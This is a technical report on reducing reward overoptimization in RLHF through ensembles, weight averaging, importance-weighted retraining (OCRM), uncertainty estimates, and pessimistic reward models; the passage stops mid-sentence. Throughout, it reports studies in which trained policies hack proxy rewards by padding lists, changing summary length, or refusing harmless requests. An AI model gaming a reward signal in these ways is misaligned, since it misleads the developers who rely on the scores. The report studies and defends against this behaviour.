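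Coste and colleagues used the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion. The five members of each ensemble trained on the same data and differed only in the random starting values of the reward head and the order of the examples. In some runs, they deliberately made 25% of the labels wrong. With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The worst-case and variance-penalised scores showed no overoptimization, but the mean score did when the labels were noisy.

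With PPO, the two cautious ensembles reduced overoptimization but did not stop it on their own. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 to the ensembles stopped overoptimization with no noticeable loss in quality. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which considerably limited the policy's improvement.

Eisenstein and colleagues obtained less encouraging results with real preference data. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes and made five reward models from each for every task, giving 25 per task at each size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on data like the training data. They disagreed much more about answers from an optimised policy, especially when the reward models came from different pretraining runs. Two reward models from different runs chose a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time.

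Reward-model ensembles worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs. In a summarisation task with best-of-n sampling, such an ensemble had a win rate of 90% against the reference policy, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble from a single pretraining run and 85.3% for an average individual reward model. However, few developers can afford five pretraining runs, and the members of most ensembles share one.

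Someone who receives an ensemble's mean score but not its members cannot calculate the worst case or the variance.

### Why an ensemble can miss an error

Even ensemble members from different pretraining runs learn from the same comparisons, so they can learn the same errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found five forms of reward hacking that their ensembles did not prevent. About 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the helpfulness data contained a list, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers did. Policies trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were twice as long and copied more from the source. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, presumably because a summary that makes fewer claims is likely to contain fewer errors.

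In the numerical example, disagreement among the reward models exposed the faulty score of 6. If all five had given 6, the mean and minimum would both be 6 and the variance zero, so none of the three formulas would have lowered the score. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles measure uncertainty fairly well for answers near the boundary between good and bad, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

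Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a general version of this point. Write member i's score as r* + b + εᵢ, where r* is the true quality, b is an error common to all members, and εᵢ is the member's own error, which averages to zero. As the ensemble grows, the individual errors cancel and its mean approaches r* + b. The policy that best balances this score against a KL penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

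π₀(y|x) · exp( (r*(x, y) + b(x, y))/β )

If b is zero, this is the policy that the true reward would produce. Otherwise, adding members only brings the policy closer to the one that fits the shared error. Because of the exponential, a small error can have a large effect. With β = 0.1, overrating an answer by 0.5 multiplies its odds against a correctly scored answer by e⁵, or about 148. Taking the minimum does not help, since b raises every member's score equally, and the variance does not depend on b.

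Ensembles therefore help with errors caused by limited data or chance differences in training, but they offer little protection against a bias that the reward models learn from the comparisons.

### Getting the benefit at the cost of one model

Running five reward models on every answer takes a lot of compute, and several methods try to avoid this. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) puts three reward heads on one shared network. In a test with 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, this design reached gold scores similar to those of three separate reward models, and training took one pass through the data instead of three. But because the heads use the same features, they also share any error in those features.

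*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) trains several complete reward models and averages their weights into a single model. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks would normally produce a useless model. It works here because the reward models start from the same pretrained model, and weights in between two such models usually still give a working reward model, a property called linear mode connectivity. Ramé and colleagues report that, in a summarisation task, a policy trained with the averaged model had a win rate of 79.4% against one trained with a single reward model.

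Weight averaging requires reward models that share a pretraining run. This limits what it can achieve, because Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles work better when their members come from different pretraining runs. Later experiments by Miao and colleagues suggest that averaging weights also works less well than an ensemble in practice. On the helpfulness prompts, InfoRM beat WARM by a wider margin than it beat the mean of an ensemble, for all four language models.

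UMM-RM, which Fu and Xue (2026) describe in *UMM-RM*, creates the variety inside a single network. It copies some of the network's layers eight times to make a mixture of experts, a design in which a router sends each token to a few of the copies. One copy is always active and is meant to learn general preferences. The other seven can specialise. After training, the method merges the copies in each layer back into one:

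Θ = αΘ₀ + g₁Θ₁ + … + g₇Θ₇

Here Θ₀ holds the weights of the copy that is always active, α is 0.75, and the other seven coefficients add up to 0.25. A final round of training on 1,000 of the original preference pairs adjusts only those seven. Once the copies are merged, the recipient has an ordinary reward model and doesn't need the preference pairs.

Training UMM-RM with TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter language model, took about two hours, compared with one for an ordinary reward model and four for an ensemble of four. Once merged, it scored answers as fast as an ordinary reward model, while the ensemble took four times as long. The best version of UMM-RM chose the better answer in 57.6% of helpfulness comparisons, against 55.0% for the mean of the ensemble. The ordinary reward model did so in 44.6%, which is below chance and makes it a weak baseline. When GPT-4.1 nano compared the resulting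 policies, the best version won 22.0% of comparisons against the mean ensemble and lost 17.6%, and the rest were ties. A version that used fewer copies at a time won 11.8% against the ensemble and lost 17.1%.

Gold scores under UMM-RM stayed well above those under the ordinary reward model, but they still declined after their peak. Fu and Xue also trained their gold model on the same human comparisons as the reward models it was meant to check, so both could have learned the same mistakes, which the gold score would not reveal. All their proxies had 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, so it is not yet clear whether the method works as well on larger models.

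## How can old preference labels be reused as the policy changes?

The reward models in the previous section stay fixed during policy training, although the policy's answers keep changing. Ackermann and colleagues' method, off-policy corrected reward modelling (OCRM), instead retrains the reward model on reweighted old pairs as the policy trains. It needs no new labels, because a person's choice between two old answers stays valid even after the policy changes.

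### Why the first fit stops being the best one

Suppose people prefer longer answers up to 100 words and shorter ones beyond that, but the reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount per word. If the first policy rarely writes more than 100 words, the reward model that best fits its answers adds reward for each word. The policy then learns to write 150 or 200 words, where the best fit would subtract reward for each word. Labelling a million more of the first policy's answers would estimate that first amount more precisely, but the amount would still be wrong for the longer answers.

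The general argument has the same form. Let L_π(θ) be the average Bradley-Terry loss of a reward model with parameters θ on pairs of answers from policy π. With unlimited data from the reference policy π₀, ordinary training finds the parameters θ₀ that minimise L_π₀. For a later policy π, the best parameters are those that minimise L_π. If θ* denotes these, then by definition

L_π(θ₀) ≥ L_π(θ*)

The two sides are equal at the start, when π = π₀. Later they generally differ, unless the reward model can represent human preferences exactly. Because the policy learns from θ₀'s scores, it can settle on worse answers than it could have reached with the same kind of reward model and different parameters.

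Ackermann and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem in which each "answer" is a point on a plane and the true reward has many peaks. Their reward model was a network with only four hidden units, too simple to match the true reward. Under ordinary training, the true reward rose at first and then fell. When they retrained the reward model with OCRM's weights after every 200,000 samples, the policy was close to optimal after three rounds.

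### How the weights work

The probability that a given pair turns up in the preference data is a product of four factors: the probability of the prompt, the probabilities that the reference policy writes each of the two answers, and the probability that a person makes the recorded choice. If the current policy had written the answers, only the two middle factors would differ. Dividing the new probability by the old one therefore cancels the prompt and the human choice, which leaves the weight

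w = π(y⁺|x) π(y⁻|x) / [ π₀(y⁺|x) π₀(y⁻|x) ]

The reward model then minimises the weighted loss

−E₀[ w · log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) ]

where E₀ is the average over the old pairs. If a pair makes up 1% of the old data but would make up 3% of data from the current policy, it gets a weight of 3 and contributes as much to the loss as it would in the new data. Statisticians call this importance weighting. In the example with length, the few old answers of more than 100 words would gain weight, and the retrained reward model would start to subtract for length.

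The method depends on the dataset containing those few answers. A finite dataset may contain nothing like the answers the current policy generates, and weighting the existing labels cannot replace the missing ones. This can happen even though language models give every possible answer a nonzero probability, which satisfies the formula's mathematical condition.

Even when the data contains such answers, the weights can become extreme, because an answer's probability is a product over its tokens. If the new policy makes each token 1.05 times as likely, a pair of 50-token answers gets a weight of 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131. The weights average 1 over pairs from the reference policy, so at most about one pair in 131 should have a weight that large. In a dataset of 278,496 pairs, the size that Ackermann and colleagues used, that is at most about 2,100 pairs. The reward model could end up depending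 mostly on these. The weighted estimate has high variance, meaning that a different sample of pairs could produce quite a different reward model.

Their error bound shows the effect of large weights. With θ̃ for the parameters that minimise the weighted loss on N pairs, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

L_π(θ̃) − L_π(θ*) ≤ 4W·ℜ + W·C·√( 2 ln(2/δ) / N )

Here W is the largest possible weight, C is the largest possible loss on a single pair, and ℜ measures how flexible the reward model is. As N grows, ℜ shrinks towards zero for ordinary parametric models, so the weighted reward model approaches the best fit for the current policy. But the whole bound is proportional to W. If the maximum weight rose from 1 to 131, the dataset would have to be about 17,000 times as large to keep the second term the same size. The bound is a worst case, and actual errors may be much smaller.

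Raising the weights to a power η between 0 and 1 flattens them, which reduces the variance. An exponent of 0.1 turns a weight of 131 into about 1.6. This adds bias because the flattened loss no longer matches the current policy's answers, and at η = 0 it is just the ordinary loss. Replacing each weight w with w/(α + (1 − α)w) also reduces the variance, since the new weight never exceeds 1/(1 − α).

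In their language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues used both, with α = 0.9 and η = 0.001. These settings reduce a weight of 131 to about 1.002, and their formula caps every weight at 1.0023. Weights can move somewhat further below 1, but a pair whose probability under the policy has fallen by a factor of 10⁴³ still gets a weight of about 0.9. The correction in these experiments was therefore slight. The error bound does not apply to it, because the proof requires the exact weights.

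### Retraining in stages

Ideally, the reward model would change after every policy update, but that would cost far too much. OCRM works in stages instead:

1. Train an ordinary reward model on the old pairs, then train the policy against it until it stops improving. In the main experiments, a stage lasted for 100,000 sampled answers.
2. Compute the probability of every old answer under the current policy and under the original one, and turn these into weights.
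3. Train a new reward model on the weighted pairs.
4. Make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty. The new reward model should be most accurate near this policy, so that is where the penalty should hold the next one.
5. Reset the network that PPO uses to predict scores, along with the optimizer's running averages, and continue training the policy. Return to step 2 for another stage.

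Shorter stages gave worse final results. Ackermann and colleagues suggest this is because the network PPO uses to predict scores is inaccurate for roughly the first 20,000 answers after each reset. Retraining added fairly little time because generating answers takes up most of the run either way. With three reward models, the whole run took 653 minutes on eight GPUs, compared with 549 for ordinary PPO.

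### Results on summaries and chatbot answers

In the experiments, an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model both labelled the preference data and judged the trained policies. One task was summarising Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. The other was following chatbot instructions from AlpacaFarm, limited to short prompts and answers. The table gives percentage win rates against the datasets' reference answers. Pythia and Qwen2.5 are families of open language models.

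| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | AlpacaFarm, Pythia 1B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 17.8 | 31.6 | 28.1 | 27.5 | 12.5 | 39.3 |
| DPO | 43.7 | 76.1 | 64.8 | 70.3 | 12.4 | 67.6 |
| PPO (GRPO for 6.9B) | 62.9 | 80.5 | 47.3 | 64.9 | 21.3 | 66.1 |
| OCRM, two reward models | 71.4 | 87.7 | 63.4 | 78.6 | 25.3 | 68.5 |
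| OCRM, three reward models | 73.6 | 89.6 | 75.4 | 79.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 |

With three reward models, OCRM beat ordinary reinforcement learning in every column, by 9 to 28 points on summaries and by about 3 on AlpacaFarm. Only the first column averages three runs, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for OCRM with three reward models. The other columns show single runs, so the small AlpacaFarm differences could be due to chance. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as labeller and judge on the summaries, the win rate was 57.0% for PPO, 62.9% for OCRM with two reward models and 70.4% for OCRM with three. OCRM also beat PPO with smaller preference datasets, although DPO did better than both when there was little data.

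These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the weights, because OCRM also moves the KL reference and resets part of PPO. Separate runs on summaries with Pythia 1B give some idea of what each change contributes. Ordinary PPO had a win rate of 59.6%, and resetting alone raised it to 60.0%. Moving the KL reference while keeping the first reward model raised it to 67.5%, and full OCRM reached 68.6% with two reward models and 71.7% with three. About two thirds of the improvement seen with three reward models was therefore possible without retraining the reward model.

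The remaining 4 points are no larger than the differences between runs with different exponents. With α = 1, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, with no visible trend. No run retrained the reward model on unweighted pairs while also moving the KL reference, which would have been the most direct test of the weights.

A follow-up study provides further evidence for moving the reference. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) kept the reward model fixed, used GRPO, and tuned the strength of the KL penalty. On the same summarization task, periodically moving the reference raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% for Pythia 1B and from 68.5% to 76.4% for Pythia 2.8B, but barely changed it for Qwen2.5 1.5B (82.5% to 82.0%). OCRM had improved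 Qwen2.5 1.5B by 9 points over PPO, so retraining may add something, but the two studies used different algorithms and settings. These results do not contradict the theory of importance weighting, but they leave open how much the heavily flattened version contributes in language models. According to Ono and colleagues, developers can also combine SignCert-PO with ante-hoc methods, which include OCRM.

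### When several models wrote the old answers

Developers who sampled the old answers from their own reference policy can compute the probabilities in the denominator of the weight as long as they kept the model. Users of a public dataset often cannot, because some of its answers may come from people or from services that do not reveal probabilities.

Using the reference policy's probabilities in place of those from the model that wrote the answers can push a weight in the wrong direction. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.010 under the model that wrote it, 0.001 under the reference policy and 0.002 under the current policy. The correct weight is 0.002/0.010, or 0.2, because the dataset contains this answer five times as often as the current policy would write it. Dividing by the reference policy's probability gives 2, which doubles the answer's influence when it should fall to a fifth.

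If a dataset records which model wrote each answer and all those models are available, each answer's original probability can be computed with the model that wrote it. Ackermann and colleagues leave data from additional policies to future work. They also discuss weighted preference optimization (WPO), a variant of DPO that weights pairs by the current policy's probabilities alone. This weighting would be correct only if the original policy had been equally likely to write any answer, which is never close to true of a trained language model. They still consider WPO a reasonable fallback when the original probabilities are unavailable. On summaries with Pythia 1B, WPO reached 47.0%, compared with 43.7% for DPO.

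### Retraining without the original probabilities

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) introduces Reward Learning on Policy (RLP), which adds the current policy's answers to the old data. After a first round of ordinary training, the policy writes ten answers to each new prompt, and a language model groups the answers that mean the same thing. If the largest group is big enough, RLP marks its answer with the highest reward-model score as preferred and a random answer from another group as rejected. RLP then trains the reward model on both the human and artificial pairs, and restarts policy training from the reference policy.

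A second version of RLP, which makes no artificial pairs, treats two answers to the same prompt as two views of the same content and trains the reward model's internal representation to keep what they share. Lang and colleagues call the approach unsupervised because nobody labels the new answers, but both versions still train on the original human preference pairs. Neither version needs the probabilities, so it does not matter who wrote the old answers.

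The artificial labels depend on the most common answer being the best. That is plausible for factual questions, where mistakes tend to differ from each other, but much less so once reward hacking has begun. If the policy has learned to refuse harmless requests, refusals may be the most common answer, and RLP would label them as preferred. *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by having GPT-4 or people score selected policy answers, which means paying for new labels.

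The evidence for RLP is mixed. On AlpacaFarm, with a 7-billion-parameter model, Lang and colleagues report win rates of 50.2% for the version with artificial pairs, 49.1% for the other version and 46.8% for PPO. In a separate test with human labels and human judges, the figures were 57.4%, 56.5% and 55.1%, respectively. In Ackermann and colleagues' own implementation, the version with artificial pairs did worse than PPO on summaries (57.1% against 62.9% for Pythia 1B), and its results varied widely between runs. On AlpacaFarm, it did slightly better than PPO with Pythia 1B and worse with Qwen2.5 1.5B.

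Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, select old pairs instead of weighting them. They pause policy training, have the policy answer the prompts in the preference data, and use an embedding network to measure how similar in style each new answer is to the two old ones. They then train the reward model on the closest 2,000 of about 75,000 HH-RLHF pairs, and repeat the procedure after a round of PPO. This method needs the human labels and fresh answers but no probabilities, so it also suits data from mixed sources. The full dataset has to stay available because the selection changes with the policy. Only 51% to 71% of the selected prompts were the same in the first and second rounds.

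Similarity to a single sampled answer is a crude substitute for a probability ratio, and the results are hard to interpret. Krishna and Sahoo trained GPT-2 medium (345 million parameters) for two rounds and tried four rules for selecting preference pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro compared the resulting policies with two others. They won 53% to 59% of comparisons with a policy whose reward model was trained on 2,000 random pairs. Against a policy whose reward model was trained on 75,000 pairs, two of the rules won 55% and the other two won 41%. The rule that did best in the first comparison selected pairs whose preferred answer resembled the policy's, but it won only 41% in the second.

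## How does the preference data show where a reward model is unreliable?

OCRM uses the old preference pairs to make the reward model more accurate for the current policy. The same pairs can also show which of the policy's answers the reward model is likely to score unreliably, so that training can rely less on those scores. Some methods estimate the uncertainty of each score, while others work on single tokens or change the reward model itself.

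### How well the data covers an answer

AdvPO starts from the matrix M, which sums hhᵀ over the feature vectors h of all answers in the preference data. For a new answer, Zhang and colleagues define the uncertainty of the score as

U(x, y) = b · √( h(x, y)ᵀ M⁻¹ h(x, y) )

where b sets the overall scale. Suppose there are only two features, and M has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because the first feature was common in the training answers and the second was rare. An answer with features (1, 0) then has an uncertainty of 0.1b, and one with features (0, 1) has an uncertainty of b. The data determines the first feature's weight ten times as precisely.

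The formula comes from a theorem showing that, with probability 1 − δ, the reward model's score differs from the true reward by at most U plus a constant. A smaller δ requires a larger b. The theorem assumes an infinitely wide network whose neural tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how training changes the network's outputs, is positive definite. The true reward is then nearly a linear function of the features, so U only has to cover errors in the reward head. Real reward models have finite width, but Zhang and colleagues defend the assumption by citing earlier work that successfully used a similar one for language models.

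The constant is an upper limit on errors in the features. Zhang and colleagues leave it out because it is the same for every answer, but the actual errors can vary between answers. If the network represents an unusual answer as though it were an ordinary one, U will be low but the score may still be wrong.

U also doesn't detect bias in the labels, because M doesn't depend on which answers people preferred. If the data contains many long answers and labellers consistently overrated them, U will still be small for those answers.

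In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested the formula with a 13-billion-parameter gold model and 7-billion-parameter proxies, after deliberately mislabelling 30% of the training pairs. During PPO training, U generally rose as the gap between the proxy and gold scores widened. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models, which together are roughly as large as one proxy, tracked this gap less closely, especially on summaries. Using five of these models did not solve the problem.

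### Uncertainty from the curvature of the loss

The Laplace approximation gives a similar formula, derived from the training loss. The loss is at its minimum at the trained head w, so nearby it looks like a parabola in every direction. If the parabola is steep in some direction, moving the head slightly that way would fit the comparisons much worse, so the data determines w precisely in that direction. Many heads fit almost equally well along a shallow direction. A finished reward model's weights show where the minimum is, but not how steep the loss is around it.

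The curvature matrix H described earlier is the second derivative of the loss with respect to w, plus λI. Like the loss, it is computed by summing over the training pairs, using the difference u between the two answers' feature vectors in each pair. The standard deviation of a new answer's score is √(hᵀH⁻¹h).

This looks much like AdvPO's formula, but M sums over single answers while H sums over differences between answers, so the two can give very different uncertainties. Suppose a fifth of the prompts are in French and both answers in every pair are in the language of the prompt. A feature that marks French text is then common in the data, so its uncertainty under M is low. But the feature cancels in every difference u, so the comparisons contain no information about its proper weight. If the policy starts answering English prompts in French, the uncertainty of these answers will be high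 under H but may be low under M. AdvPO's bound does not account for such cases.

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, extended the Laplace approximation beyond the head. They trained their reward model with low-rank adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to the network's fixed weights, and estimated how precisely the data determines the adapter weights. The variance of a score is then

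Λ(x, y) = jᵀ H⁻¹ j

where j is the gradient of the score with respect to the adapter weights, and H is now the curvature for those weights. For a linear head alone, the gradient of w·h with respect to w is h, which gives the earlier formula. The adapter version can also reflect uncertainty about the features, but it needs a gradient through the network for every new answer. It still needs the training pairs to compute H. A million adapter weights would give H a trillion entries, so in practice developers have to approximate it.

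Yang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of either the standard deviation √Λ or the variance Λ from each reward-model score. They tested both penalties with best-of-n sampling on up to 12,500 answers per prompt from a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. With the ordinary reward model, the gold score eventually fell as n grew. Both penalties improved the gold score considerably, by similar amounts. The reward model had only 70 million parameters, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

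### Comparing the estimates

*RewardUQ* tests four methods under the same conditions:

- the Laplace approximation for a linear head
- an ensemble of 20 small heads on one frozen network
- an ensemble of eight low-rank adapters
- dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a DPO-trained model and measures how much its implied score varies

AdvPO's formula was not included, and the Laplace approximation for the head is its closest relative among the four.

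Each method gives every answer a range of plausible scores. A prediction counts as confident if the ranges for the two answers do not overlap. If a method ranks T pairs correctly and F pairs wrongly, and is confident about C₁ of the correct ones and C₂ of the wrong ones, its overall rating is

C₁/(T + 0.2F) − C₂/(F + 0.2T)

Suppose a reward model ranks 800 of 1,000 pairs correctly, and is confident in 400 of those rankings and in 20 of its 200 mistakes. Its rating is 400/840 − 20/360, or about 0.42. If it were confident in 100 of the mistakes, its rating would drop to about 0.20.

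The Laplace approximation performed best in most settings, but did worse than the small heads when the training data was UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 62,000 pairs. The starting model made a larger difference. The Laplace approximation and the small heads, which both leave the network frozen, worked much better on Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of models already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. On the general-purpose Qwen3 models, they did worse than the adapters and dropout. Ratings improved less and less as models got larger, which *RewardUQ* attributes to larger models being more overconfident.

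The Skywork results also suggest that a developer who has a finished reward model but lacks the original pairs could fit a new head to a public dataset and compute H from that dataset. In those results, H used only the pairs that fit the new head, at most about 273,000, and not the 26 million that had shaped the features. The developer's uncertainty estimates would apply to the new head and would depend on how well the public data matched the intended use.

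All these ratings come from RewardBench, and the study left out reinforcement learning to keep its noise out of the comparison. The ratings therefore do not show which estimate would best prevent reward hacking during reinforcement learning, when the policy's answers may be much less familiar to the reward model than those in a benchmark.

### Training against the worst plausible reward head

An uncertainty estimate can simply lower each answer's score, as in the experiments by Yang and colleagues. AdvPO uses it differently. It treats as plausible every head w′ that satisfies

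(w′ − w)ᵀ M (w′ − w) ≤ b²

This uncertainty set is an ellipsoid around the trained head, narrow in directions that the data covers well and wide in the others. The policy is then trained to do as well as possible under the least favourable head in the set:

max over π, min over w′: E[ w′·h(x, y) ] − E[ w′·h(x, y_ref) ] − β · KL

Here y is the policy's answer, y_ref is a reference answer, and KL is the usual divergence from the reference policy.

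The inner problem has an exact solution, so AdvPO doesn't have to search for the worst head. Let g be the mean feature vector of the policy's answers minus that of the reference answers. The policy's average lead over the references is w·g, and the head that makes it smallest is

w′ = w − b · M⁻¹g / √( gᵀM⁻¹g )

In the example with two features, if w = (1, 1), g = (1, 1) and b = 0.5, the worst head is about (0.995, 0.50). The well-covered feature keeps almost all of its weight, while the poorly covered one loses half. The policy's lead falls from 2 to about 1.5. AdvPO scores answers with this worst head, which changes as the policy, and therefore g, changes.

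AdvPO is less pessimistic than a penalty on each answer because the same head has to apply to all answers. For two answers with features (0, 1) and (0, −1), separate penalties would subtract b from both scores, but no single head can lower both, because reducing the second feature's weight lowers the first score and raises the second by the same amount. Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO's total penalty is never larger than the average of the separate ones. Ono and colleagues explain that in SignCert-PO, which needs no preference data for its uncertainty set, the worst head can differ from answer to answer.

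The reference answers limit the pessimism further, because only differences from them count. Without them, g would be the policy's mean feature vector, and the worst head would reduce the weight of poorly covered features even if good answers normally have them. The reference answers help only if they are reasonably good. They can be answers people approved or answers from the reference policy, so they need not come from the preference data.

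Zhang and colleagues first tested AdvPO against their gold model with no KL penalty. PPO's gold score rose and then fell, while AdvPO's stayed high. They then trained 7-billion-parameter policies with reward models fitted to real human preferences. GPT-4 compared the policies' answers to 200 HH-RLHF prompts and their summaries of 100 Reddit posts, judging each pair twice, once in each order. If it called a tie or its two verdicts disagreed, three people voted. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that AdvPO won and lost, and the rest were ties.

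| AdvPO against | HH-RLHF: won | HH-RLHF: lost | Summaries: won | Summaries: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0 | 20.0 | 75 | 18 |
| PPO with reference answers | 35.5 | 25.0 | 55 | 39 |
| AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5 | 30.5 | 74 | 17 |
| Separate penalties using the same U | 36.0 | 24.5 | 67 | 30 |
| Penalties from three 3B reward models | 43.0 | 30.5 | 77 | 20 |

AdvPO won more comparisons than it lost in every row, but the reference answers seem to explain much of its success on summaries. Its lead over PPO on summaries fell from 57 points to 16 when PPO also used reference answers. With 100 summaries, a 16-point lead could be due to chance. The models date from 2023 and are weak by current standards.

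The scale b has to be tuned because the set may not contain the true head if b is too small, and the policy learns little if b is too large. Zhang and colleagues tried values of 1, 5, 10 and 15 for b² and chose the one that kept the average uncertainty stable late in training and gave the highest reward on validation prompts.

### Penalising unfamiliar tokens

Dai and colleagues' method, BSPO, detects unfamiliar text one token at a time. They call a token unsupported if the reward model's second output, the token predictor, gives it a probability below 1 in 10,000.

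Answers collected from ordinary PPO training were each paired with the initial policy's answer to the same prompt, to test whether unsupported tokens are a sign of unreliable scores. In three training runs, the proxy reward model agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of pairs without unsupported tokens, about as often as on ordinary test data, but on only 58% to 62% of pairs with them. The share of answers containing such tokens grew during training.

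BSPO changes the network that PPO uses to predict a finished answer's score from a partly written one, and leaves the reward model's scores unchanged. It trains this network to predict a very low value, −15 in the main experiments, immediately after an unsupported token, which leads PPO to make that token less likely. If a policy uses only supported tokens, the predictions are the same as in ordinary training. Dai and colleagues prove that an idealised version of BSPO converges to the policy that is best, according to the reward model, among those that use only supported tokens.

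In the proof, a token counts as unsupported only if its probability is exactly zero. Language models give every token some probability, so the practical version needs a threshold. Thresholds from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million worked well, while 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million slowed the improvement.

In tests where a gold model supplied the preference labels and the proxy reward models had 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, BSPO's gold score rose throughout training and ended higher than those of PPO, a KL penalty and two kinds of ensemble. A more realistic test used a reward model trained on the UltraFeedback preferences, with GPT-4o judging the answers. PPO won 50.8% of comparisons with the initial policy after 79 steps, but only 46.8% after 158. Over the same period, BSPO's win rate rose from 57.5% to 61.5%. An ensemble that used the lowest of its members' scores won 51.8% after 158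 steps.

BSPO cannot correct errors on familiar text. For example, a policy can pad an answer with ordinary phrases without using any unsupported tokens, although BSPO's answers stayed much shorter than PPO's in these experiments. Dai and colleagues say that the method assumes a well-trained reward model, and that for an unfamiliar prompt there may be no answer the reward model can score reliably.

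### Making the reward model itself pessimistic

Many reward models can fit the same comparisons about equally well and still disagree about the answers a policy would exploit. PET, which Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, introduced, looks for one that rates those answers as low as the data allows. It starts from an ordinary trained reward model and fine-tunes it to minimise

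E[ r(x, y_best) ] − E[ r(x, y_ref) ] + c · L(r)

For each prompt, the reference policy generates 64 answers, and y_best is the one the current reward model scores highest. The reference policy also generates y_ref, which is sampled with less randomness. L(r) is the Bradley-Terry loss on the preference data, and c controls how closely the reward model must keep fitting that data. The experiments used c = 10.

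Each step lowers the score of the currently favoured answer relative to the reference answer. If the comparisons show that answers of this kind are good, lowering the score increases the loss, so the two terms oppose each other. If the data contains little about such answers, the score can fall without this opposition. PET therefore needs neither M nor H, and it adjusts the whole network instead of only the head.

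PET computes the loss L(r) on the labelled pairs that trained the original reward model, drawing a new batch at every step. Unlike M and H, it therefore needs people's judgements as well as the answers. After fine-tuning, PET no longer needs the pairs, and policy training uses the fine-tuned model like any other reward model.

Xu and colleagues tested PET on Reddit summaries with 1-billion-parameter models. The table gives the KL divergence from the reference policy and the win rates against human-written summaries, as judged by Qwen2.5-32B.

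| Reward model used for PPO | Win rate with KL penalty | KL | Win rate without KL penalty | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic (PET) | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward model led to severe reward hacking and PET did not. But PET's best result was hardly better than the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty. PET won 57.2% of direct comparisons against PPO with the penalty, but only 50.1% against DPO. It helped more with best-of-n sampling, where it raised the win rate from 28–34% to 37–39%, depending on n.

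Xu and colleagues prove that, with enough data, best-of-n sampling with PET's reward model does about as well as any best-of-n policy that the data covers. The proof assumes that one of the available reward models matches the true reward exactly, and it does not extend to PPO. Best-of-64 sampling has a KL divergence of at most about 3.2, while the PPO policy reached 114, far beyond the answers that PET had learned to mark down. Only the experiment shows that the scores remained reliable there.

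### Sharing a summary of the data

Publishing M or its inverse in place of the preference pairs would be practical even for larger reward models. With 4,096 features, as in a reward model built on LLaMA-7B, M has 16.8 million entries. At four bytes each, they take up about 67 megabytes, or about half that if the owner stores each pair of mirrored entries once. This report infers from the formulas that an owner could share M and keep the pairs private. Zhang and colleagues neither propose this nor discuss what M might reveal.

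M contains no text and no record of which answers people preferred, but it could still reveal whether a particular text was in the data. Anyone with M and the reward model can compute hᵀM⁻¹h for a text they suspect was included. This value is always below 1 for an answer in the data. Suppose λ is 1 and an unusual answer's feature vector has a squared length of 100 and is at right angles to those of all other answers. The value is about 0.99 if the answer was included and 100 if it was left out. For a common kind of answer, the value is small either way, so the risk is greatest for rare ones, such as a conversation about one person's unusual circumstances.

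Small datasets are easier to probe because M shows which directions their answers leave empty. A thousand pairs, for example, contain only 2,000 answers, which cannot span a 4,096-dimensional feature space. Updating M can also expose a single answer. If the owner deletes one answer at somebody's request and publishes M again for the same reward model, the two matrices differ by that answer's hhᵀ. An outsider could use this difference to recover the answer's feature vector, except for its sign, and compare it with the features of candidate texts.

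Adding random noise to M would make such tests less reliable but also make the uncertainty estimates less accurate. Sharing BSPO's token predictor could be riskier, because language models sometimes memorise passages from their training data and repeat them word for word.

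## What can be done with the reward model's weights and fresh samples alone?

AdvPO and the Laplace approximation use the preference data to estimate which parts of the reward head are uncertain. Ono and colleagues' SignCert-PO (Sign-Certified Policy Optimization) uses only the trained head w and the features of the policy's new answers. It calculates how much the head would have to change before training pushed a given answer in the opposite direction, and gives more weight to answers that need a larger change.

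### Why the sign of the advantage matters

In GRPO, each sampled answer contributes A·∇log π(y|x) to the policy update. The gradient ∇log π(y|x) is the direction in which the policy's parameters would have to move to make the answer more likely, and the advantage A scales it. After a small step of size η along one answer's contribution, the logarithm of that answer's probability changes by about

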